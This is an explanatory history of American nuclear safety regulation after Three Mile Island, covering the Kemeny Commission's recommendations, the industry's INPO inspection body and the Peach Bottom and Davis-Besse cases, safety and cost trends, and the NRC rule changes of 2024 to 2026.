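The resident inspector program was about a year old at the time of the accident, and Three Mile Island did not have a resident inspector. Carter told the NRC to speed up its plans for an inspector at every reactor site, and the agency later assigned at least two to most sites. Resident inspectors walk around the plant every day, which makes it harder to complete an inspection from the utility's records, as the inspector for TMI-2 had done. They also get to know the people they inspect, so the NRC moves them to other sites after some years. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

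### The recommendations and their outcomes

The NRC answered the Kemeny Commission's recommendations one by one in NUREG-0632, published in November 1979. It could say little more than what it intended to do about most of them, and it could not itself carry out the most radical one, which concerned its own commissioners. Carter said on December 7 that he agreed fully with "the letter and the spirit and the intent" of the recommendations, which he counted as 44, and asked agencies to implement virtually all of them.

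The table below covers the main ones, judged by what eventually took effect.

| Recommendation | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the five commissioners with a single administrator | Refused | Carter's 1980 reorganization strengthened the chairman |
| Create a permanent committee to oversee reactor safety | Altered | A temporary advisory committee, which ended under President Reagan |
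| Make licenses depend on approved state and local emergency plans | Adopted, later altered | Rule of 1980; from 1987 the NRC could accept a utility's plan instead |
| Give FEMA the lead in off-site planning | Adopted | Carter's decision of December 1979 |
| Stock potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, for the public | Refused at first | From 2001 the NRC required states to consider it |
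| Put new plants far from large populations | Not carried out | The NRC began work on a rule in 1980 and then shelved it |
| Accredit the schools that train operators | Altered | Accreditation went to the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| Improve control rooms and accident instruments | Adopted | Action Plan requirements, completed over about a decade |
| Analyze operating experience systematically | Adopted | New office in 1979, new reporting rule in 1984 |
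| Strengthen inspection and enforcement | Adopted | Resident inspectors and higher fines |
| Set deadlines for open safety issues | Altered | The NRC ranked issues by priority but often let them run for years |
| Replace the safety-related label with a scale of priorities | Refused at first | A voluntary alternative in 2004 |
| Allow one combined hearing for construction and operation | Adopted late | Rule of 1989, which utilities first used for a plant in the 2000s |
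| Create an office to press safety issues in license hearings | Refused | The regular staff kept that role |
| State how the agency trades safety against cost | Altered | Safety goals in 1986, without the presumption in favor of safety |

The NRC mostly adopted recommendations that added something to a plant or to its own staff. It was slower to change the concepts behind licensing, and it kept the design-basis accident and single-failure analysis. In 1980 it began to consider a rule requiring plants to be designed for accidents that badly damage the core. In 1985 it decided that existing plants were safe enough without such a general rule, and in 1988 it asked each utility to search its own plant for weak points. This search went well beyond what any applicant had done in 1978, but it did not change what an applicant had to prove to get a license.

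The NRC may have kept the safety-related label because abandoning it would have meant reconsidering the equipment lists behind every license it had issued. A new indicator, by contrast, could go into 70 plants without casting doubt on anything else in them.

### Why the five commissioners stayed

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator in the executive branch, whom the president would appoint from outside the agency and could dismiss. It thought that five people with equal votes had left nobody clearly in charge. The response to the accident was a good example. On March 30, 1979, the commissioners met at their offices in downtown Washington and debated whether to advise an evacuation. They had poor information and spoke by telephone to the staff's emergency center in Bethesda, Maryland. Joseph Hendrie, the chairman,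 told them that he and Pennsylvania's governor were like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions. Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry also recommended a single administrator.

The argument for keeping the commission was that it would be more independent than a single administrator. An administrator who serves at the president's pleasure can act quickly but will find it hard to resist the president's energy policy. In December 1979 that policy was to replace imported oil, partly with new reactors. Five members with staggered terms are harder to pressure, and a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent. Critics of nuclear power had as much reason as the industry to value this independence, since one of their complaints was that the old Atomic Energy Commission had been too close to the government's plans.

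Carter also faced a legal obstacle. A president could reorganize agencies by submitting a plan to Congress, but he could not abolish an independent regulatory agency that way. Carter would have needed an ordinary statute, which Congress could have amended or left in committee for years. He could use a plan to give the chairman more power, and it would take effect unless one house voted it down.

Carter sent Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 to Congress in March, and it took effect on October 1. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the power to set policy, make rules and decide cases. The chairman became the agency's principal executive officer and spokesman, and the executive director for operations reported to him. He proposed people for the senior posts, and the other commissioners kept a vote on the most important ones. In an emergency he alone could exercise the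 agency's powers, but he had to keep the other commissioners informed. This dealt directly with what had gone wrong on March 30, 1979. The plan did less about the Kemeny Commission's complaint that nobody had set safety policy, because policy still needed three votes.

Carter had also promised a chairman from outside the agency, but the Senate never voted on his nominee, Albert Carnesale of Harvard. John Ahearne, who was supposed to be a temporary chairman, served until March 1981. President Reagan then gave the post back to Hendrie, who had been chairman during the accident. Nunzio Palladino, an engineering dean from Pennsylvania, replaced him that summer.

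The Commission had proposed an oversight committee of up to 15 members that would examine the agency and the industry and report to the president and Congress. Carter instead created a more modest advisory committee by executive order in March 1980 to keep him and the public informed of progress. Its chairman was Bruce Babbitt, who had sat on the Kemeny Commission. The committee could criticize the NRC but not compel it to act, and because it existed only by executive order, the next administration could let it lapse without asking Congress. It was the only body assigned to judge whether the reforms were working, and it disappeared while utilities were still putting them in place.

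### New attitudes or more requirements?

The Commission had asked for new attitudes, and warned that without them more regulations might make things worse. Much of what it feared seems to have happened in the early 1980s. Utilities were installing instruments, rewriting procedures, training staff and answering letters all at once, often with the same few engineers. In 1981 senior NRC managers visited utilities to ask how they were coping, and concluded that the pace of the agency's demands had created a potential safety problem of unknown size. The NRC then set up a committee to screen new requirements before issuing them.

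Some of the requirements changed how people worked, which is about as close as a regulator can get to changing attitudes. Symptom-based procedures, for example, require operators to check whether the core is being cooled, regardless of their attitude to safety. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all the water supply to its steam generators for about 12 minutes, and its PORV stuck open again. An operator promptly shut the block valve, and the crew restored the water before the core was damaged. The event also revealed badly maintained equipment and a safety parameter display that wasn't working, so the utility had met the requirement for a display but got little benefit from it.

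The NRC became less preoccupied with licensing, but only partly because of the reforms. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and by the end of the 1980s the agency had very few left to license. It would have turned its attention to reactors already in operation regardless of what it had learned from the accident, and nobody can say how the reformed agency would have behaved if it had had a hundred applications to review.

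The pressure to spare utilities expense existed even without new license applications, and it was a harder test of the regulator. In the fall of 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year because similar reactors had dangerous cracks where the control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. But the staff then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the owner's costs. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion and said the staff had made a reasonable safety judgment based on what they knew.

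## The inspection body the industry set up for itself

The utilities started work on their own inspection body before the NRC published its first list of requirements. A press release on June 28, 1979, three months after the accident, described the planned institute, according to an NRC letter from that summer. The utilities founded it that December as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with offices in Atlanta.

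William Lee of Duke Power, who chaired INPO's board, explained the reasoning to the NRC's commissioners in March 1980, in a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said the utilities had learned that they were wrong to equate safety with compliance, and that they now understood their "interdependence". A second accident might have ended the industry, and the first, in Pennsylvania, had already hurt the owner of a well-run reactor in North Carolina, because the NRC had stopped licensing everyone's plants and much of the public had lost confidence in all of them.

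The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO, refers to this predicament. According to a summary by the consultancy Stoneturn, Rees found that the utilities also hoped to escape stricter regulation by the NRC.

INPO charged each utility one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A point cost about $39,000 in 1980, so the owner of one site with two reactors paid about $117,000. By the March meeting, 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had paid and none had refused. INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. Two members of the Kemeny Commission, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford, joined its advisory council.

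### How an evaluation worked

Wilkinson planned to send teams of six to eight people to each plant for one or two weeks. Most would be INPO's own staff, but he wanted one or two on loan from other utilities, who would go home having seen good and bad practice at many plants. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that by 1991 INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months.

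The team judged a plant against numbered "performance objectives", which covered more than the NRC's regulations and set standards above the legal minimum. Under one objective, managers were to monitor and improve the plant's work. INPO let the utility decide how to meet each objective. Wilkinson wanted to base the standards on the best performance at existing plants, so that the standards would rise as those plants improved.

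Zack Pate, Wilkinson's successor, attached papers from several evaluations to a letter in January 1988. They show how a team evaluated Peach Bottom, a plant with two operating reactors downstream from Three Mile Island, in December 1985. The evaluators watched one shift hand over to the next and noted, for instance, that one operator thought a running pump was out of service. They grouped such observations into findings, added a recommendation to each, and identified the problems they had also reported the year before.

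Pate then sent extracts, with the worst passages marked in the margin, to James Everett, the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Four days later Everett and his second in command, John Austin, attended an exit meeting where the team presented its findings. Pate had asked to see the two men privately afterwards to discuss INPO's overall rating, on a scale whose lowest category was 5. After a low rating, INPO sent a small team to check on progress and held the next full evaluation early.

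INPO also gathered the industry's top executives once a year and announced which plants had done well and which badly. Stoneturn calls this "management by embarrassment".

INPO kept its reports from the public. It gave them to the utility and to one insurer, and let the NRC read them on condition that it did not publish them. Wilkinson had told the commissioners in 1980 that the results would be "part of the public record", so INPO seems to have decided later to keep them secret.

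### Why utilities listened

INPO had no legal authority over its members, but it had some influence over their insurance. The utilities set up an insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to help pay for replacement electricity after an accident. Under the original plan, payments would start six months after an accident and run for two years, at $2 million a week in the first year and $1 million a week in the second, or about $156 million in total. The premium would be about $1.7 million a year per reactor. Lee expected INPO eventually to certify which utilities were eligible for cover. By late 1984 the insurer was requiring Philadelphia Electric to let it see INPO's evaluations. The insurer may rarely have threatened to withdraw cover, since in 1992 the National Research Council was still recommending that chronic poor performers face that threat.

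INPO also accredited the programs that trained plant staff. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told the reporter Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). This is probably the closest INPO came to holding a regulator's power.

The NRC could shut down a plant, while INPO could only criticize it, but for years the two bodies coordinated badly. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. The next year it cut the number to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar evaluations more thoroughly. Yet in April 1985 the GAO reported, in *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants*, that the NRC did not use INPO's evaluations when planning its inspections.

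### What INPO knew about Peach Bottom

INPO first gave Everett and Austin a serious warning in January 1985, after an evaluation the previous month found that the plant's performance was declining. Managers there were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they thought head office might overrule them.

INPO's December 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO put the plant in its lowest category, as it had only three of the 44 plants evaluated since its last visit there. At the exit meeting, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five items, and the discussion focused on those. Pate later wrote to Everett that Everett's company was using its knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting and that improvement had the highest priority.

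When an INPO team returned in April 1986, it recorded that the shift technical advisor, whose job was to think clearly in an emergency, had kicked a control room operator behind the knee, making the operator's legs buckle. Neither supervisor in charge reprimanded the advisor.

The NRC had independently reached a similar view of the plant. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it saw as a pattern of inattention and complacency. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

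Neither INPO nor the NRC had discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986, found some improvement and raised its rating to 4. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, the NRC found that by the end of March 1987 operators on the night shift had been sleeping for at least five months, so they had started by about the end of October, before INPO's exit meeting on November 12. The staff prepared for INPO's visits, and the operators presumably stayed awake during them. The NRC apparently missed the sleeping too, although it had inspectors at the plant all year.

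Engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The plant's operating company had hired six of them in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management without success and then went to the NRC, which received the information on March 24, 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later, after confirming part of it, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, saying it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

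Witnesses in the company's internal investigation described worse behavior. One recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and paper-ball fights. The company blamed the operators, but INPO held head office responsible. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed. After an evaluation in September, INPO put the plant back in category 5. At a meeting in October, Everett asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

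On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to the committee's chairman that the operators' behavior was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked Everett to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned in February and Everett retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a local activist group, attributes both departures to the letter. That August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. It also proposed fines for 33 operators, its first for individual operators. One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

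Stoneturn cites Rees's account of Peach Bottom as an example of INPO getting a plant's managers replaced. INPO did diagnose the problem well, pointing to head office more than two years before the shutdown. But the executives kept their jobs while the problems continued. They left only after the NRC had closed the plant and a letter marked "private and confidential" had become public. Newspapers later put the cost of the shutdown at $250 million to $300 million.

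Pate's advice on oversight is also open to question. He urged the company to limit the extra monitoring it was adding outside the normal chain of command, because he thought it would make managers less accountable. He also thought that resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. That may be true, but those engineers were also outside the chain of command, and without them the sleeping might have gone on much longer.

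### Should the findings be secret?

INPO told the GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. It argued that a company held publicly accountable would concentrate on meeting requirements and stop aiming for excellence.

The Peach Bottom papers support the first part of this argument. In April 1986 a supervisor responsible for work outside the control room told INPO's team that he seldom left the control room to help the operators outside. He might not have said so for publication. But the company's executives were defensive even though INPO had kept its criticism private. Secrecy seems to have helped INPO get information from the staff, but it also made the findings easier for executives to ignore.

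INPO could have published its ratings while keeping its notes private. The Sillin Report, a review the industry commissioned in 1985, recommended naming the plants that performed excellently and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn, this was the report's only recommendation that the industry rejected. Ratings still leak occasionally. The electrical workers' union IBEW has reported that Arkansas Nuclear One rose to the top rating, 1, two years after reportedly getting a 3 on a scale of 1 to 4.

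Secrecy also affected what the NRC published. The GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had not issued a public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already told the utilities. These omissions were few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but the public had no way of knowing about them. Public Citizen, a group founded by Ralph Nader, compared INPO's reports with the NRC's and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Nader's side fought for years in court to make INPO's reports public and finally lost in 1993.

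From August 1990 the NRC required its inspectors to read INPO's evaluations, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports. But the inspectors could not copy the evaluations or base regulatory action on them. If they read about a serious problem, they could ask the utility how it was responding. NRC staff told the GAO that they usually knew about such problems already, and could not name a case in which they had followed one up.

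### Would it work elsewhere?

In 2011 the federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and people have since proposed something similar for AI developers. Rees's idea of mutual hostages explains why each utility wanted the others to be careful, but not why any utility let INPO inspect its own plants, since it could benefit from the other utilities' inspections while avoiding the cost and embarrassment of its own. Fear of another accident, the insurer and the NRC probably all helped to keep utilities from refusing inspection.

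The utilities also had less reason than most companies to keep secrets from one another. In 1980 they were mostly regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. Philadelphia Electric could let Duke Power's engineers into its control room without losing customers to Duke, and it could hope to recover the cost of safety improvements from its customers. INPO survived after many states opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s, so the monopolies may have mattered more for founding it than for keeping it going.

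Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but some newer reactor companies are hesitating. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. These companies compete for investors and customers, and most firms now exploring new reactors have never built one. The newer companies' reluctance may be temporary, since many are years from producing electricity and INPO is already talking to several of them.

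In the early 1990s, INPO accused the NRC's regional staff of intruding on plant management, and the NRC's chairman asked his inspector general to investigate, according to the Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections.

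This resembles the reasoning about the two valves at TMI-2, each of which was not held to strict rules because the other was there. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, utilities will have less reason to fear the NRC when they ignore INPO's advice. Well-run companies might follow that advice anyway, but Philadelphia Electric's executives resisted it even when the NRC was fining them.

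## Whether reactors became safer, and at what cost

American reactors had far fewer mishaps in the late 1990s than in the years after the accident. The NRC used the term "significant events" for the incidents that mattered most for safety. By the industry's figures, the average reactor had 2.38 of them in 1985 and 0.10 by the end of 1997. The reforms probably account for some of the decline. But in the same years utilities gained experience and had stronger financial reasons to keep their reactors running, and about a dozen reactors closed for good, including some poor performers.

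### Unplanned shutdowns at 47 reactors

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) compared the risk of an unplanned shutdown before and after the accident. More than 70 percent of these shutdowns began with a scram, the sudden insertion of the control rods. A scram at high power strains equipment, and other parts may then fail. At TMI-2, a fairly ordinary disturbance and a scram preceded the failures that wrecked the core.

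One study covered all 5,349 stretches of operation that began between 1976 and 1991 at 47 reactors that were in commercial operation before 1976. The average stretch lasted 26 days in 1976–79, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91.

Counting shutdowns per year would have been misleading, because a reactor that spends months out of service for modifications has less time in which to fail. The risk also changes during a stretch of operation, and is highest in the first days and again after a long run. So they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long things last before they fail:

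h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + b·x)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned shutdown at a given moment for a reactor that has run for t days. The baseline h₀(t), which is the same for every reactor, describes how this risk changes over a stretch of operation. The number a is specific to one reactor in one period, x describes the circumstances of the stretch, such as the time since the last refueling, and b gives their effect. If a reactor's a falls by 0.69 from one period to the next, its risk halves, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

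The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 44 to 54 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none.

David and colleagues thought the timing suggested that the reforms caused this, though they did not claim to have proved it. Reactors usually improve with age as their owners fix faults, but the improvement slows after about ten years. At these reactors it sped up after 1985, when most were entering or well into their second decade. By then utilities had finished many of the changes in training and control rooms. The number of full-scale simulators, for instance, rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

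Financial incentives are a rival explanation for the improvement. The 27 reactors that improved lost 125 fewer days a year in total to unplanned shutdowns, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. Utilities had more reason to save this money after the accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, note that state regulators became more likely to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers at the same time as the NRC became stricter. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

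The improvement was also greatest at the worst reactors, where the NRC and INPO presumably concentrated their efforts. The risk fell significantly at 12 of the 15 worst reactors but at only 3 of the 15 best. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because a reactor with few shutdowns provides little data and has little room to improve. The risk at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin, one of the best, fell by more than 60 percent, but that was a small drop relative to the industry's average.

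The study followed the same reactors throughout, so closures cannot explain much of the result. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama dropped out of the comparison for the last period because it did not run then. Management seems to have mattered a good deal. In 10 of 11 groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner, the reactors did not differ significantly from one another, while similar reactors with different owners often did.

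Three Mile Island's Unit 1 had the lowest risk of a shutdown of any reactor in 1976–79, a quarter of the average, yet it shared the valve problem that played a large part in the accident at Unit 2. A low rate of shutdowns is therefore a poor guide to whether a plant can withstand a rare combination of failures.

### Has a meltdown become less likely?

No American power reactor core has melted since 1979. The country's water-cooled reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown per 450 reactor-years, one would expect ten more meltdowns by now, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 20,000.

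The record suggests that reactors became safer after Three Mile Island but doesn't prove it, because one accident is very little evidence about the earlier accident rate. If the true rate was one in 2,000 reactor-years all along, and the country was unlucky in 1979, one would expect two or three more accidents since then, with about a 10 percent chance of none.

Engineers also estimate the risk by calculation. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safety system would fail to respond, and multiply. If a disturbance happens once a year, and the backup water supply fails once in 10,000 attempts and the remaining cooling once in 10, that sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years on average. The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences.

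Estimates of how often a reactor will suffer severe core damage have varied widely. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the frequency at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, based on two plants. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) used actual incidents from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220. INPO argued that this was much too high. In 1988 the NRC asked each utility to search its plants for weak points. The resulting estimates averaged around 1 in 10,000, and the average had fallen severalfold by the mid-2000s.

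Some of that last decline occurred because utilities fixed weak points found in the searches, and some came from better models with fewer pessimistic assumptions. Utilities made most of these estimates after the reforms, so the estimates do not allow a fair comparison with the plants of 1978.

After states began opening their electricity markets in the 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors or moved them into companies that depended on market revenue. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety got worse at these reactors, and some signs that it improved. A plant earns nothing while it is shut, so the owners may have had a motive for good maintenance that had little to do with the NRC.

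### The hole in the reactor lid

The Davis-Besse reactor is probably the best single test of whether the NRC had learned to act on warnings. In March 2002, workers found a cavity in the reactor's lid. The water in a pressurized water reactor contains boric acid, which eats through ordinary steel if it leaks and concentrates. The NRC had known this for years, and in 1988 it required utilities to have programs for finding such leaks.

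Signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse were visible well before 2002. Rust kept clogging the filters on the radiation monitors, so workers had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. Photographs from a refueling in 2000 show red-brown deposits running down from the reactor's lid. Yet the plant scored well on the indicators the NRC used to decide which plants needed more attention, much as Unit 1 at Three Mile Island had looked excellent when judged by its record of shutdowns.

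An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew from other plants. The Kemeny Commission had reached much the same conclusion in 1979. The NRC later estimated that the reactor had roughly a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, about 60 times the level the agency treats as acceptable.

Still, the NRC spread the warning better than it had after Davis-Besse's valve stuck in 1977. In early 2001 workers at Oconee, in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. Within months the NRC had asked the owner of every pressurized water reactor what it knew about its lid, and had pressed the most vulnerable plants to inspect. Workers found the cavity during the inspection that followed. But the agency remained reluctant to make a utility pay for an early shutdown,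 and its inspectors had not examined Davis-Besse closely enough.

Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown cost its owner more than $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The company also paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

### What utilities and their customers paid

Cleaning up TMI-2 took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Devanney complains that the utility recovered only $47 million from Babcock and Wilcox in a settlement, and that customers, who had done nothing wrong, paid most of the bill through higher prices.

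Other plants lost money mainly through time out of service. Refueling took about 8 weeks on average before the accident and more than 14 weeks after it, partly because utilities used these outages to install what the NRC required. Six extra weeks every 18 months is about 8 percent of a reactor's time. At the replacement cost of roughly $380,000 a day implied by David and colleagues, the extra weeks add about $16 million to each refueling. Utilities also employed eight times as many people in training in 1989 as in 1979, while the number of operating reactors grew by only two thirds.

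The requirements were more expensive at plants still under construction, where a change could mean tearing out finished work and redoing engineering calculations. Delay cost money even when nobody was working, because the utility went on paying interest.

Some of these costs resulted from an earlier fire at the Browns Ferry plant. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. The NRC's strict fire rules came out in 1980, so utilities were rerouting cables to prevent another such fire while they were also rebuilding control rooms because of Three Mile Island. Nobody seems to have produced a reliable figure for Three Mile Island's share of the costs.

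### Costs were rising well before 1979

Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a new reactor per kilowatt of capacity rose by 142 percent from the end of 1971 to the end of 1978, before the accident. Regulators were adding requirements throughout the 1970s, but utilities were also building much larger plants than they had experience with, and often changed the design during construction.

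Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. They found that among 48 American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500 in 2010 dollars, or about 23 percent for each year later that construction began. Another 51 reactors, finished after the accident, cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

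The accident does not explain all of the difference in cost between the two groups. The reactors that had already run into trouble were the most likely to be unfinished in March 1979. One begun in 1970, for example, was atypical if it was still incomplete nine years later. The second group would therefore have been more expensive even without the accident.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected in a published reply that overnight costs do not reflect the cost of delay, because they leave out interest. Delay is one of the main ways the accident could have made plants more expensive, so overnight costs understate its effect on the plants under construction. However, including interest would also bring in the very high interest rates of the early 1980s, for which the NRC was not responsible.

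*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. It also found that the cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation accounted for only part of that increase.

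A critic of the NRC could reply that regulation is one reason a plant needs so many engineers and supervisors. If an inspector demands a document for every weld, the cost of the paperwork is counted as supervision. That seems right as far as it goes, so the figure for indirect expenses does not show how much regulation cost. The timing of the cost increases is firmer evidence. Reactors had been getting rapidly more expensive for most of a decade before the accident, so the accident probably made an existing problem worse.

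### The backfit rule and the safety goals

The NRC's managers had worried since 1981 that they were asking for too much at once, and over the following years the agency limited its own power to add requirements. A rule it adopted in 1985 required the staff to show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the increase was worth the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because it might have let the NRC consider costs even when deciding whether a plant met the legal minimum of "adequate protection" of the public.

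In 1988 the NRC reissued its rule on when it can require changes to existing plants. Under that version, the agency does not consider cost when a plant needs a change to reach adequate protection or to comply with rules that already apply to it. For improvements beyond that, the staff has to show that the benefit justifies the cost.

In the 1980s the NRC valued each person-rem it prevented at $1,000. (A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people.) Suppose a better valve costs $3 million and would reduce the public's expected dose by 50 person-rems a year for 30 years. The benefit is 1,500 person-rems, or $1.5 million, so the valve fails the cost-benefit test if there are no other savings. If engineers had estimated the chance of an accident to be three times as high, the benefit would be $4.5 million and the valve would pass. The result therefore depends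 on estimates of accident frequency, which have been wrong by a large factor before.

The rule requires the staff to justify each safety improvement, which nearly reverses the presumption in favor of improvements that the Kemeny Commission had proposed. But it also addresses the Commission's complaint that the agency piled up regulations without knowing which ones mattered.

In 1986 the NRC tried to define how safe a nuclear plant should be. Its safety goals stated that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC later adopted a working benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which for 100 reactors would be an average of one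 damaged core a century.

The goals are a policy, not a requirement, but they give the agency a point at which it can stop requiring further safety measures. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff proposed filters for the emergency vents of American reactors similar to those that had melted down. The staff calculated that the filters' benefits were worth less than their cost, but argued for them on other grounds. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters.

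### The rewrite of 2024 to 2026

By the 2020s both parties in Congress had come to agree that the NRC asked for too much. In 2024 the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the agency to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. According to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. The regulator had had no duty to promote nuclear power since the split of 1974.

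The order's preamble contrasts the 133 reactors the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorized since then that have entered service. This comparison makes the NRC look worse than it should, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978 and the agency had few new applications to approve.

The main changes had reached these stages by the fall of 2026:

| Change | Latest step |
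|---|---|
| Licensing framework for reactors of any type (Part 53) | Final in March 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy Department and military reactors | Final in October 2026 |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Published on November 3, in force for new cases from December 3 |
| Simpler licensing for very small reactors (Part 57) | Proposed; comments closed in June 2026 |
| Overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July 2026 |
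| Radiation protection | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed in July 2026 |

The July licensing proposal is the broadest, with 17 measures in 553 pages. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to get a final version to the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. That would be slightly after the order's deadline of November 23, 2026.

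The White House ordered the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any additional radiation, however little, adds some risk of cancer. The agency reviewed the assumption and kept it because it found no scientific support for a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But it proposed to drop the principle that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits.

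Public hearings will be much quicker. They will have limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A hearing will start once a board accepts an objection, without waiting for NRC staff to finish their technical review. Opponents kept some rights that the NRC had proposed to restrict, and can still appear without a lawyer, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

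The new deadlines do not cover enforcement cases like the one on restarting Unit 1 after the accident, but that case shows the risk of such limits. The evidence that operators had cheated on their examinations emerged about two years after the NRC ordered a hearing, so an 18-month limit would have closed the case before the board learned of the cheating.

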